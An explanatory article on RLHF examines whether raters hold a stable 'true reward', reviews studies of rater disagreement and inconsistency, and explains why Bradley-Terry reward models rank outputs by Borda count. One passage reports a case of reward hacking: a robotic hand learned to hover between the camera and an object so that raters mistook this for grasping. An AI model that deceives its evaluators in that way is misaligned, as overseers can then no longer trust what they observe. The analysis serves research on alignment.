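# Inconsistent Human Feedback and the Idea of a True Reward in RLHF

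## What does RLHF assume about the people who rate its outputs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or score outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or, in an early experiment, a simulated robot's backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that most later work follows, using Atari games and simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3, and the developers of chatbots such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat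 also adopted it.

The standard mathematics of RLHF assumes that raters' judgements are noisy readings of one fixed score, the true reward. Critics, especially Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that raters differ from one another and that each rater's preferences shift with context and over time. The debate often mixes three questions that need separate answers: whether one person has a stable reward, whether a group shares one, and whether comparison data could reveal either.

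### From one click to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a public data set of people's feedback on chatbot answers. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and suggests checking the latest sources. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

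RLHF starts by collecting raters' choices between answers. Each choice enters the training data as a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. The rater may have chosen the winner for a correct name, its length or its modest tone, and the record doesn't show which. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors compare answers to some 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had each contractor rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

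The second step fits the reward model, usually a language model whose final layer now gives a single number. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives over 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

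Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. Suppose the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers start with equal scores. The rater's click for Ramaphosa then gives a loss (minus the logarithm of the click's probability) of 0.69, and widening the gap to 1 in Ramaphosa's favour reduces it to 0.31. At that gap, a click for Zuma would give a loss of 1.31 and push the scores back together. For a single pair judged many times, the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds, which is about 1 if 73 clicks in 100 favour Ramaphosa. Because the probabilities depend only on gaps, adding ten points to every score changes none of them, so comparisons can never fix a reward's absolute level, as Liu and colleagues point out.

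In the third step, the chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to score higher. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as. At the exact optimum, the odds of one answer over another are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start and the gap is 1, it ends up giving the preferred answer 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5, and almost always at τ = 0.1. So even if a real minority of clicks favored the other answer, the chatbot may almost never give it.

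When 73 of 100 clicks favor A, treating the other 27 as errors loses nothing if they were slips, as they probably were for a question about who holds an office. But the formula has a single reward function, r, and no term for who clicked or why. One rater who wavers, choosing A 73% of the time, produces the same gap in scores as a hundred steady raters of whom 73 always choose A and 27 always choose B. In both cases, the formula treats the minority clicks as random error around a single score. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however easy the comparison.

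Later refinements often still assume that all raters share one reward. One common variant multiplies the score gap by a reliability number for each rater. This lets raters track the reward closely or loosely, but a rater who wants something else is treated as just unreliable. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

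### What "true reward" can mean

"True reward" can mean at least three things. A personal reward is a stable set of valuations that one rater holds before being asked and then reports by choosing an output. A shared reward is one such set held by everyone in the rater pool. A summary score is the set of numbers that best reproduces the raters' choices, with no claim about what any rater thinks.

The founding papers sometimes treat the learned reward as a summary score and sometimes as an estimate of a true reward. Christiano and colleagues say it can be read as a predictor of preferences if it is viewed as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", which is close to a summary score. In some of their experiments, they replaced the human with a program that always preferred whichever clip earned more points in the underlying task, so the researchers had supplied a true reward themselves.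 Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

Evidence for one kind of reward is poor evidence for another. Consistent raters with opposed tastes each have a personal reward, but they don't share one. A summary score can be fitted even to choices that form a cycle. Suppose raters compare each pair equally often and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margin. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a coin toss for every pair, although raters favor one option in each. So a reward model's training without trouble doesn't show that it reflects any of the raters' preferences.

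*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides this into three linked assumptions: each person has a preference about the output, the rating task captures it, and aggregation recovers the signal when raters disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues think these hold reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already have stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. The assumptions plausibly hold for many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, including the South African question. They are much less safe for judgements of political neutrality or emotional support.

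Inconsistent raters can still yield an accurate reward estimate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models a rater's score as depending on the rater's state at the time, such as stress or attention. If states vary independently around a stable target, their effects average out as more labels are collected. But if working conditions push most raters the same way for a long time, more labels won't remove the shift. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and doesn't show that it has happened in any deployed model.

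### The "doubly-misspecified" problem

Casper and colleagues surveyed RLHF's weaknesses at every stage. They begin from the standard formal model, in which a single human H has "desires consistent with some reward function". Feedback is y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the example shown and ε is random noise. They later call the standard way of fitting a reward model to human values "doubly-misspecified", meaning that it misrepresents both the individual and the group.

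They argue that a reward function represents an individual's values poorly. A person's preferences change over time and depend on circumstances that aren't included in the reward model's input. The formulas linking preferences to choices are also wrong in various known ways. Modelling human irrationality more accurately might help, but it can make learning the reward harder and less efficient. They add that using a reward at all "might be unwarranted".

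They argue that one reward function can't represent a society of people who differ in preferences, expertise and abilities. Reported agreement rates between raters, or between raters and researchers, range from 63% to 77%. Current techniques model these differences as noise, so the majority prevails where preferences conflict, and under-represented groups may lose out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the survey when it warns that feedback data may not encode one stable preference function, and gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long.

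The survey sorts problems into "tractable" ones, which better practice within RLHF could reasonably address, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. It classes mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable and both claims about reward functions as fundamental. But a careless mistake and a real change of mind both reach the reward model as one click that conflicts with another, so applying the survey's distinction to actual data requires some way to tell them apart.

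Appendix B, which gives the reasons for each label, is milder than the main text. It calls the claim about individuals "marginal" because better modelling can reduce the problem in practice, though nobody can model context perfectly and doubts about rewards as such remain. The survey is inconsistent about the strength of this claim. The main text calls values "difficult to represent", while Appendix A states that they are not representable. Appendix B describes the societal problem as a limitation of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF specifically.

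That last concession is right, since any system that behaves the same way towards everyone has to settle their disagreements somehow, whatever method trained it. But it understates the problem with RLHF. In its standard form, RLHF also treats the disagreement as error, so nobody has to decide how to settle it and the majority prevails by default. This narrower fault looks tractable by the survey's own test, since the survey recommends algorithms that explicitly model several raters.

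Appendix A offers a fuller model of how feedback arises. It replaces the single human with a distribution of humans, and separates the people who help produce the examples from those who judge them. Each acts in a particular context c. A function v stands for what the rater actually gets to see of the model π and its output:

y = f(v(π, x), H, c)

A robotics case in the survey shows most clearly why v is needed. Raters watched flat renderings of a robotic hand in a three-dimensional scene and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead, because the raters couldn't distinguish this from grasping.

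This description drops the noise term and the reward function from the standard model. It attributes the variation that used to count as noise to the person, the context and the view. That makes it more accurate but harder to use. It explains where clicks come from but gives the chatbot no quantity to maximise, and most of its inputs are hidden context, which affects the judgement but never reaches the reward model.

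### Can a reward express one person's goals?

The claim about individuals leans on an older debate over the reward hypothesis. This is the thesis, due to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They describe a goal as a preference ordering over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express such a goal if and only if the ordering meets five conditions:

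- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare these" is not allowed.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when each comes mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference in their value by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, and changes nothing else about the comparison.

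The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947) for describing a person's choices with a single utility function. The last is new and makes it possible to build up the utility step by step. It matters for AI agents that work through long tasks, but hardly matters for a chatbot trained like that of Ouyang and colleagues, where an episode is one prompt and one answer and so has only one step.

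Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, extend an earlier workshop paper titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They prove that single rewards cannot express most tasks of three kinds: those with several objectives, those that call for caution about risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done (always being able to return to the start, for instance). To count as expressing a task, a reward must rank all behaviours correctly, because training in complex settings seldom reaches the optimum and the ranking of imperfect behaviours then determines the outcome. That standard seems right for chatbots too. A weaker standard, which only requires the reward to make one chosen behaviour optimal, is nearly trivial to meet. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how: assign a reward of +1 to the desired action and −1 to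 anything else.

The result on risk does not carry over to RLHF, because it concerns rewards that accumulate over many steps. With a single answer, one can build the caution into the score. The result on several objectives does carry over. Skalse and Abate show that one reward can stand in for several only if it is a weighted sum of them, and they compare this to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining individuals' utilities into a group's.

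Suppose one user values short answers at 1 and long ones at 0, and another user does the reverse. A designer who wants to do as well as possible for the worse-off user would have the chatbot use each style half the time, which gives each user 0.5 on average. Using only one style would leave one of them with 0. No single score can rank the mixture above both pure styles, because the mixture's expected score is always an average of theirs. The same problem arises with one person who wants an answer to be both accurate and kind and won't trade one for the other at a fixed rate. More generally, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable.

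This only partly vindicates the claim about individuals. Casper and colleagues cite Bowling and colleagues among their grounds for doubting rewards, but Bowling and colleagues prove an equivalence and say explicitly that they neither affirm nor refute the reward hypothesis. They also answer the objection from human irrationality by distinguishing how people behave in pursuit of a goal from whether the goal itself can be rationally expressed. That defence is sound for a designer who can state a coherent goal, but it is much weaker in RLHF, where the evidence is raters' clicks. A rater might have coherent goals and still click in ways that don't reveal them.

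Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that "essentially none" of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions hold for raters in practice, because their preferences drift during labelling, shift with framing and are sometimes circular. This general claim goes beyond what the theorems can establish, because they only specify the conditions that raters would have to meet.

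The way researchers collect the data can also hide a failure of completeness. Christiano and colleagues let raters say they couldn't compare two clips, but left those pairs out of the data set, so the remaining data satisfied completeness by construction. Anthropic's rating scale for early versions of Claude had eight points and no midpoint, so raters had to choose every time.

Bradley-Terry also requires more than a consistent ranking. The gaps between scores add up, so if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Raters could rank every output consistently and still not match that figure. Anyone with enough repeated comparisons can check this prediction.

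## How inconsistent are raters, and is the inconsistency just noise?

Casper and colleagues gathered agreement rates of 63% to 77% from RLHF projects of 2020 to 2022. These rates are fairly low, since two people choosing at random would agree on half of all comparisons. But they don't show whether raters disagreed because they made mistakes or because they wanted different things.

Suppose two pools of raters compare answers A and B. In the first, everyone thinks A is better but clicks B by mistake 16% of the time. In the second, nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer A and 16% prefer B. In either pool, two randomly chosen raters agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²).

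Asking raters the same question twice distinguishes the two pools. Raters in the error-prone pool repeat their first choice only 73% of the time, while raters in the mistake-free pool always do. More generally, let p be a rater's probability of choosing A. If each choice is independent, raters' rate of agreement with themselves exceeds their rate of agreement with one another by twice the variance of p across the pool. If the two rates are equal, the raters have no lasting differences about that pair. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) recommend measuring both rates, and found in a systematic review that researchers rarely report self-agreement.

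Agreement rates also depend on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared AI-generated research ideas, two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one rater called a tie and the other didn't. Raters can also differ without either being wrong. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because an item can be ambiguous or have several correct answers.

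### What splits raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual raters' judgements in two data sets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and four raters compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one.

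A pair of answers counts as "diverging" if raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where every rater saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Counting only pairs where each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it, the shares fall to 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, which reverses their order.

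These shares are not enough to rule out noise. Ignoring ties, four raters who want the same thing but each click the wrong answer 12% of the time would split on 40% of pairs. So the case against noise depends on why the raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each data set and listed ten causes of disagreement. Several causes can apply to one pair, so the frequencies add up to about 160%.

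| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
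| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect individual taste, not rater error. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. In an example of an underspecified prompt, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One answer described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited.

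That is plausible, but their method can't establish it. Their list of causes has no category for a rater's careless click, so the researchers couldn't have recorded one. The category "errors in an answer" refers to the chatbot's mistakes, which one rater may miss or mind less than another. The researchers also had to infer the causes. A 300-word difference between two answers is a possible reason for raters to disagree, but it doesn't prove that length decided anyone's choice.

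Because the samples are small, the larger frequencies are uncertain by about ten points either way. Three of the researchers also labelled the causes of 50 new disagreements from each data set. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. That is moderate, so the table is a reasonable guide to why raters disagree, but its proportions are only approximate.

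### The same rater, asked twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM, whose raters give scores on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. They used a language model that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683), compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673).

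Neither figure cleanly measures inconsistency. In PRISM, the researchers matched the prompts but not the answers. Only 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had the same answer, and scoring different answers differently isn't inconsistent. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The share is about the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, probably because PRISM raters often score several chatbots' answers to one prompt, as with the South African question.

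In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Four of these pairs differ in ways that should matter, such as the age of the children at risk. The other three, in a single researcher's judgment, ask for the same thing in different words, so they test raters' consistency better. On those three, 71% of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less between the two versions, and 17% differed by more than 30. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

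The strictest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which one rater scored the same answer, from the same chatbot to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. On three occasions, one person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello", and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases): the rater holds no real opinion and answers because the task demands it. The idea goes back to Converse's 1964 study of political surveys, in which people's answers to the same question months apart were often almost unrelated.
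- Constructed preferences (14 cases): the rater forms a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.
- Measurement artifacts (4 cases): the rater misreads the answer or the task. One gave 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
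- Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case): the rater cares about the issue but hasn't made up their mind. This one gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a claim about people who lead insurrections.

The researchers selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The labels are also partly circular, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content. That makes it unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges received that label. A rater who becomes more generous overall would also look inconsistent on a 100-point scale while ranking every answer in the same order.

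Retesting comparisons avoids that last problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their preference in 74% of the comparisons where they had first rated one answer "much better" (34 of 46), and in 59% of those where they had rated it "slightly better" (17 of 29).

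These people agreed with themselves about as often as different raters agreed with each other in the early RLHF projects. The two rates come from different tasks. If they came from the same task, there would be little room for lasting differences between raters. Participants could also say the second time that the answers were about the same, which counted as a failure to repeat their choice. With only ten people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance, though it goes in the expected direction.

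Raters can be more consistent when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. But one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so even some of these raters might count as inconsistent by the 15-point standard of Ghafouri and colleagues.

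People can also fail to notice when an answer isn't the one they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People didn't object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

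This technique, known as choice blindness, shows that people can defend a choice they never made, but not that they would choose differently if asked again. The page displayed only one answer, so people had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice the swap. Some explanations still drew on the answer the person had chosen.

### Do inconsistent raters bias the data?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings downward. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. A rater with a ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

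But this ratio compares scores for different prompts within a theme, so it doesn't measure whether people change their minds about the same prompt. Some of those prompts may really be worse than others. The scale also stops at 100, so severe raters have less room to vary.

Suppose a lenient rater gives five mild prompts 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and five harmful ones 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A strict rater scores every prompt 40 points higher, up to a maximum of 100, so the harmful prompts get 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. On the harmful theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 0.30 and the strict rater's is 0.13. The strict rater looks more than twice as consistent, although the two never rank a pair of prompts in opposite orders. Dividing by each rater's own variance doesn't remove this effect of the 100-point cap.

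Scores are similarly compressed at the bottom of the scale. Two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs averaged 6 points for harm, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Two equivalent questions about security research averaged 48 and 49, and 22% of raters scored them that far apart. A ceiling effect probably explains part of the link between consistency and severity, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no test for one. Measuring how much it explains would require repeated ratings of the same prompts.

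The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, based on a simulation that draws five raters at a time and sets the threshold for harm at 50 points. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when the simulation uses only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flip when it uses only the less consistent half. The 18.6% may include both sets of flips. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips only about 11% of verdicts. A flip also doesn't show which verdict is right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

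### Taste, instability or noise?

Zhang and colleagues attribute disagreement between raters mostly to differences of taste, while Ghafouri and colleagues find that raters often have no settled preference. These findings are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues never asked a rater to judge the same pair twice. Someone who chose the 53-word answer about necklaces may always like short answers, or may have been in a hurry that day. Length explains the choice in both cases, but only a lasting taste would justify training a personal reward model for that rater. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same raters to judge the disputed pairs again.

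Defenders of the standard approach can argue that the contradictions are mostly due to inattention, which better pay or screening could reduce. Ghafouri and colleagues say inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures with that claim. Their better evidence is that age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predict a rater's inconsistency ratio, and that the ratio varies over four times as much between themes as between raters. This counts against blaming a few bad raters, but it doesn't rule out ordinary lapses by everyone. The person who scored "Hello" three different ways, for example, may have been careless with a trivial item.

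A more technical reply is that a richer noise model, such as one that gives each rater and each item its own reliability, could account for the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the patterns. They object that a non-attitude carries no information about values, while a constructed preference carries some, so training should treat them differently. This seems right, but it is partly an argument for collecting better data, because one click per rater and pair isn't enough to distinguish the two without further assumptions. Their other objection, that standard noise models can't handle a bias towards permissive ratings, is weaker because it relies on the link that a ceiling may partly explain.

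The last reply is that errors average out over many labels. Random errors largely do, because they shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. Wu tested this by flipping labels in a public data set of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the altered data. Flipping a random 30% of labels changed which response the smaller model scored higher in 20% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the narrowest score gaps changed it in 40%, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random.

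This matters because raters seem most likely to change their answers on close calls, judging by the small three-day retest. But the experiment exaggerates the damage those changes would do, because it reversed every close call, while raters with no real preference would reverse only about half.

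## What does a reward model learn when raters want different things?

Random errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores, but lasting differences between raters can change which output scores highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on mixed feedback with the standard method ranks outputs by the Borda count, so developers who use RLHF are applying a voting rule, usually without having chosen it.

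### Hidden context

In place of a true reward r(a), Siththaranjan and colleagues assume a utility u(a, z), the value of output a in context z. The rater's choice depends on both, but the reward model receives only a, so z is hidden context. The share of clicks for a over b is then the probability of drawing a z for which u(a, z) is higher than u(b, z), counting ties as half. They apply this to four situations:

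- Differing raters: z is the rater's identity.
- Mixed instructions: z is the criterion the rater applied, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
- Partial information: z is something the rater knows and the reward model doesn't, such as the date.
- Irrationality: z adds a random amount to the rater's estimate of each output.

Because the framework uses the same symbol for a mistake and a deeply held value, developers can't use it to decide which differences should count.

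Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks its users which answers they prefer, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users don't qualify and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it, while 20% do qualify and gain 20. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out, so the fitted score gap is ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39.

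The last step of RLHF can make this much worse. With a weak penalty (τ = 0.1), a chatbot that initially mentioned the grant in half its answers ends up mentioning it in about one in a million, even though no rater in this example clicked by mistake or changed their mind.

### From clicks to a Borda count

With only two outputs, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most raters prefer. With more, it ranks them by Borda count, which is how often raters prefer each output to the others on average.

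*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, even though three of the five people like blue best.

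A reward model gives the same ranking because of the point at which training stops improving it. At the best fit, no small change to any score reduces the loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this means that every output a satisfies

Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(c))) = Σ P(a preferred to c)

where both sums run over all the other outputs c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. An output with a higher score always has more predicted wins. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, the output with more actual wins must have the higher score.

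For the colours, the best fit gives green a score of 0, blue 1.24 and red 1.55:

| Comparison | People who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the totals match. Red's two percentages add to 140 in both columns, and blue's add to 120 (60 + 60 among the people, 42 + 78 in the model). Fitting these totals leads the model to predict that most people prefer red to blue, when most prefer blue.

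Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and argue that a chatbot should return the majority's choice. That isn't obvious, because red gives the group more in total if each step down a person's ranking is an equal loss to them. Blue's supporters put red second, while red's supporters put blue last. The result's dependence on green is a clearer fault. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about red or blue. So a developer can change which answer wins by changing which other answers raters see. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that near-copies of an existing option can also change the winner.

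The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose two of blue's three supporters claim to like green more than red. Red drops to 5 points, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. To do this on purpose, raters would have to know roughly how others will vote and care about the outcome. Contractors who follow a company's instructions probably don't, but users with a stake in the chatbot's answers might. Most other voting rules can be manipulated too, so this is a weaker objection to the Borda count in particular.

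### Where the theorem stops applying

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any output any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so they can't adjust each score separately.

This restriction can make matters worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that when reward models take a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting one can score A above B even when every rater prefers B, which an unrestricted model would never do. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) found similar failures in more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks.

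Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between raters keeps the model's weights from growing large. With its weights limited in this way, the model fits the comparisons that affect the loss most, and may misrank a pair of nearly identical outputs even when every rater agrees on which is better. For reward models that are weighted sums of features, they show that this failure disappears if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space and the two outputs always differ by the same amount. Both teams built their examples to make the method fail, so the proofs don't show how often real reward models contradict unanimous raters.

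More features bring a model closer to the unrestricted case. But Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that when a model distinguishes more outputs, the preferences among them also contain more cycles, which no single score can fit. In their tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

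### Does RLHF respect majorities after all?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well if it breaks such basic rules of voting. They answer that developers usually have only one rater judge each comparison. They prove that, under this assumption, an output that beats every other in the data gets the highest score, and that if the majority verdicts form a complete ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

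When one rater judges each pair, an output that beats every other output must rank first. This is a special case of the Borda theorem. Each comparison is won or lost outright, so an output's Borda count is the number of other outputs it beats.

But the "majority" in each comparison is then a single person. Suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each pair of colours. Red always beats green, and it also beats blue 40% of the time, which puts it first. Blue, the colour that most people prefer, wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three choices form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. So the model follows the majorities in the data but usually doesn't rank blue first. A reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts probably averages over this chance variation, which would bring back the 60–40 splits and with them the Borda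 count.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on raters. For data with several raters per pair, they propose training only on the majority's choice. Blue then wins both of its comparisons and comes first. But the same change would turn the 80% of clicks against the Pell Grant into 100%, removing the preferences of the students who need it from the training data.

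### What comparisons can't reveal

Majority rule may be the wrong standard anyway. In the college example, the problem was that the reward model missed the option with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count instead averages how high each rater ranks an output among all outputs. A student who gains 20 units of utility from an answer and one who gains 2 count equally if the answer is each student's favourite.

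The two standards agree when hidden context acts like simple noise. If individual judgements deviate from each output's average utility independently, and with the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks outputs by average utility. Raters who want the same thing and make random mistakes meet these assumptions. The grant example doesn't, because judgements deviate by −4.2 for most users and +16.8 for the rest when the grant is included, but don't deviate when it is left out, which is worth 0 to everyone. A rater who likes long answers doesn't meet them either, because that rater's deviations go the same way for every long answer.

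Outside such cases, even agreement between majorities and averages isn't enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example in which option A has the highest average utility and wins 60% of its comparisons against each of options B and C. B still comes first because it beats C 90% of the time.

A different training method can't solve the problem in general. Suppose output A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer A and half prefer B. However much data it has, any method that uses only these comparisons will produce the same ranking for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them. In the college example, if eligible students gained only 2, the clicks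 would be the same, but mentioning the grant would do slightly more harm than good.

The proof assumes that the rater always picks the better option in each context. If raters make more mistakes when they care less, as the Bradley-Terry model implies, click rates contain some information about how much they care. Applied to each user separately, the formula predicts that the grant answer would win 42% of comparisons if eligible students gained 20, and 39% if they gained 2. A tenfold difference in benefit changes the win rate by only three percentage points, and the answer loses either way. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about RLHF's average usefulness, provided that the training data resemble what the model produced before RLHF.

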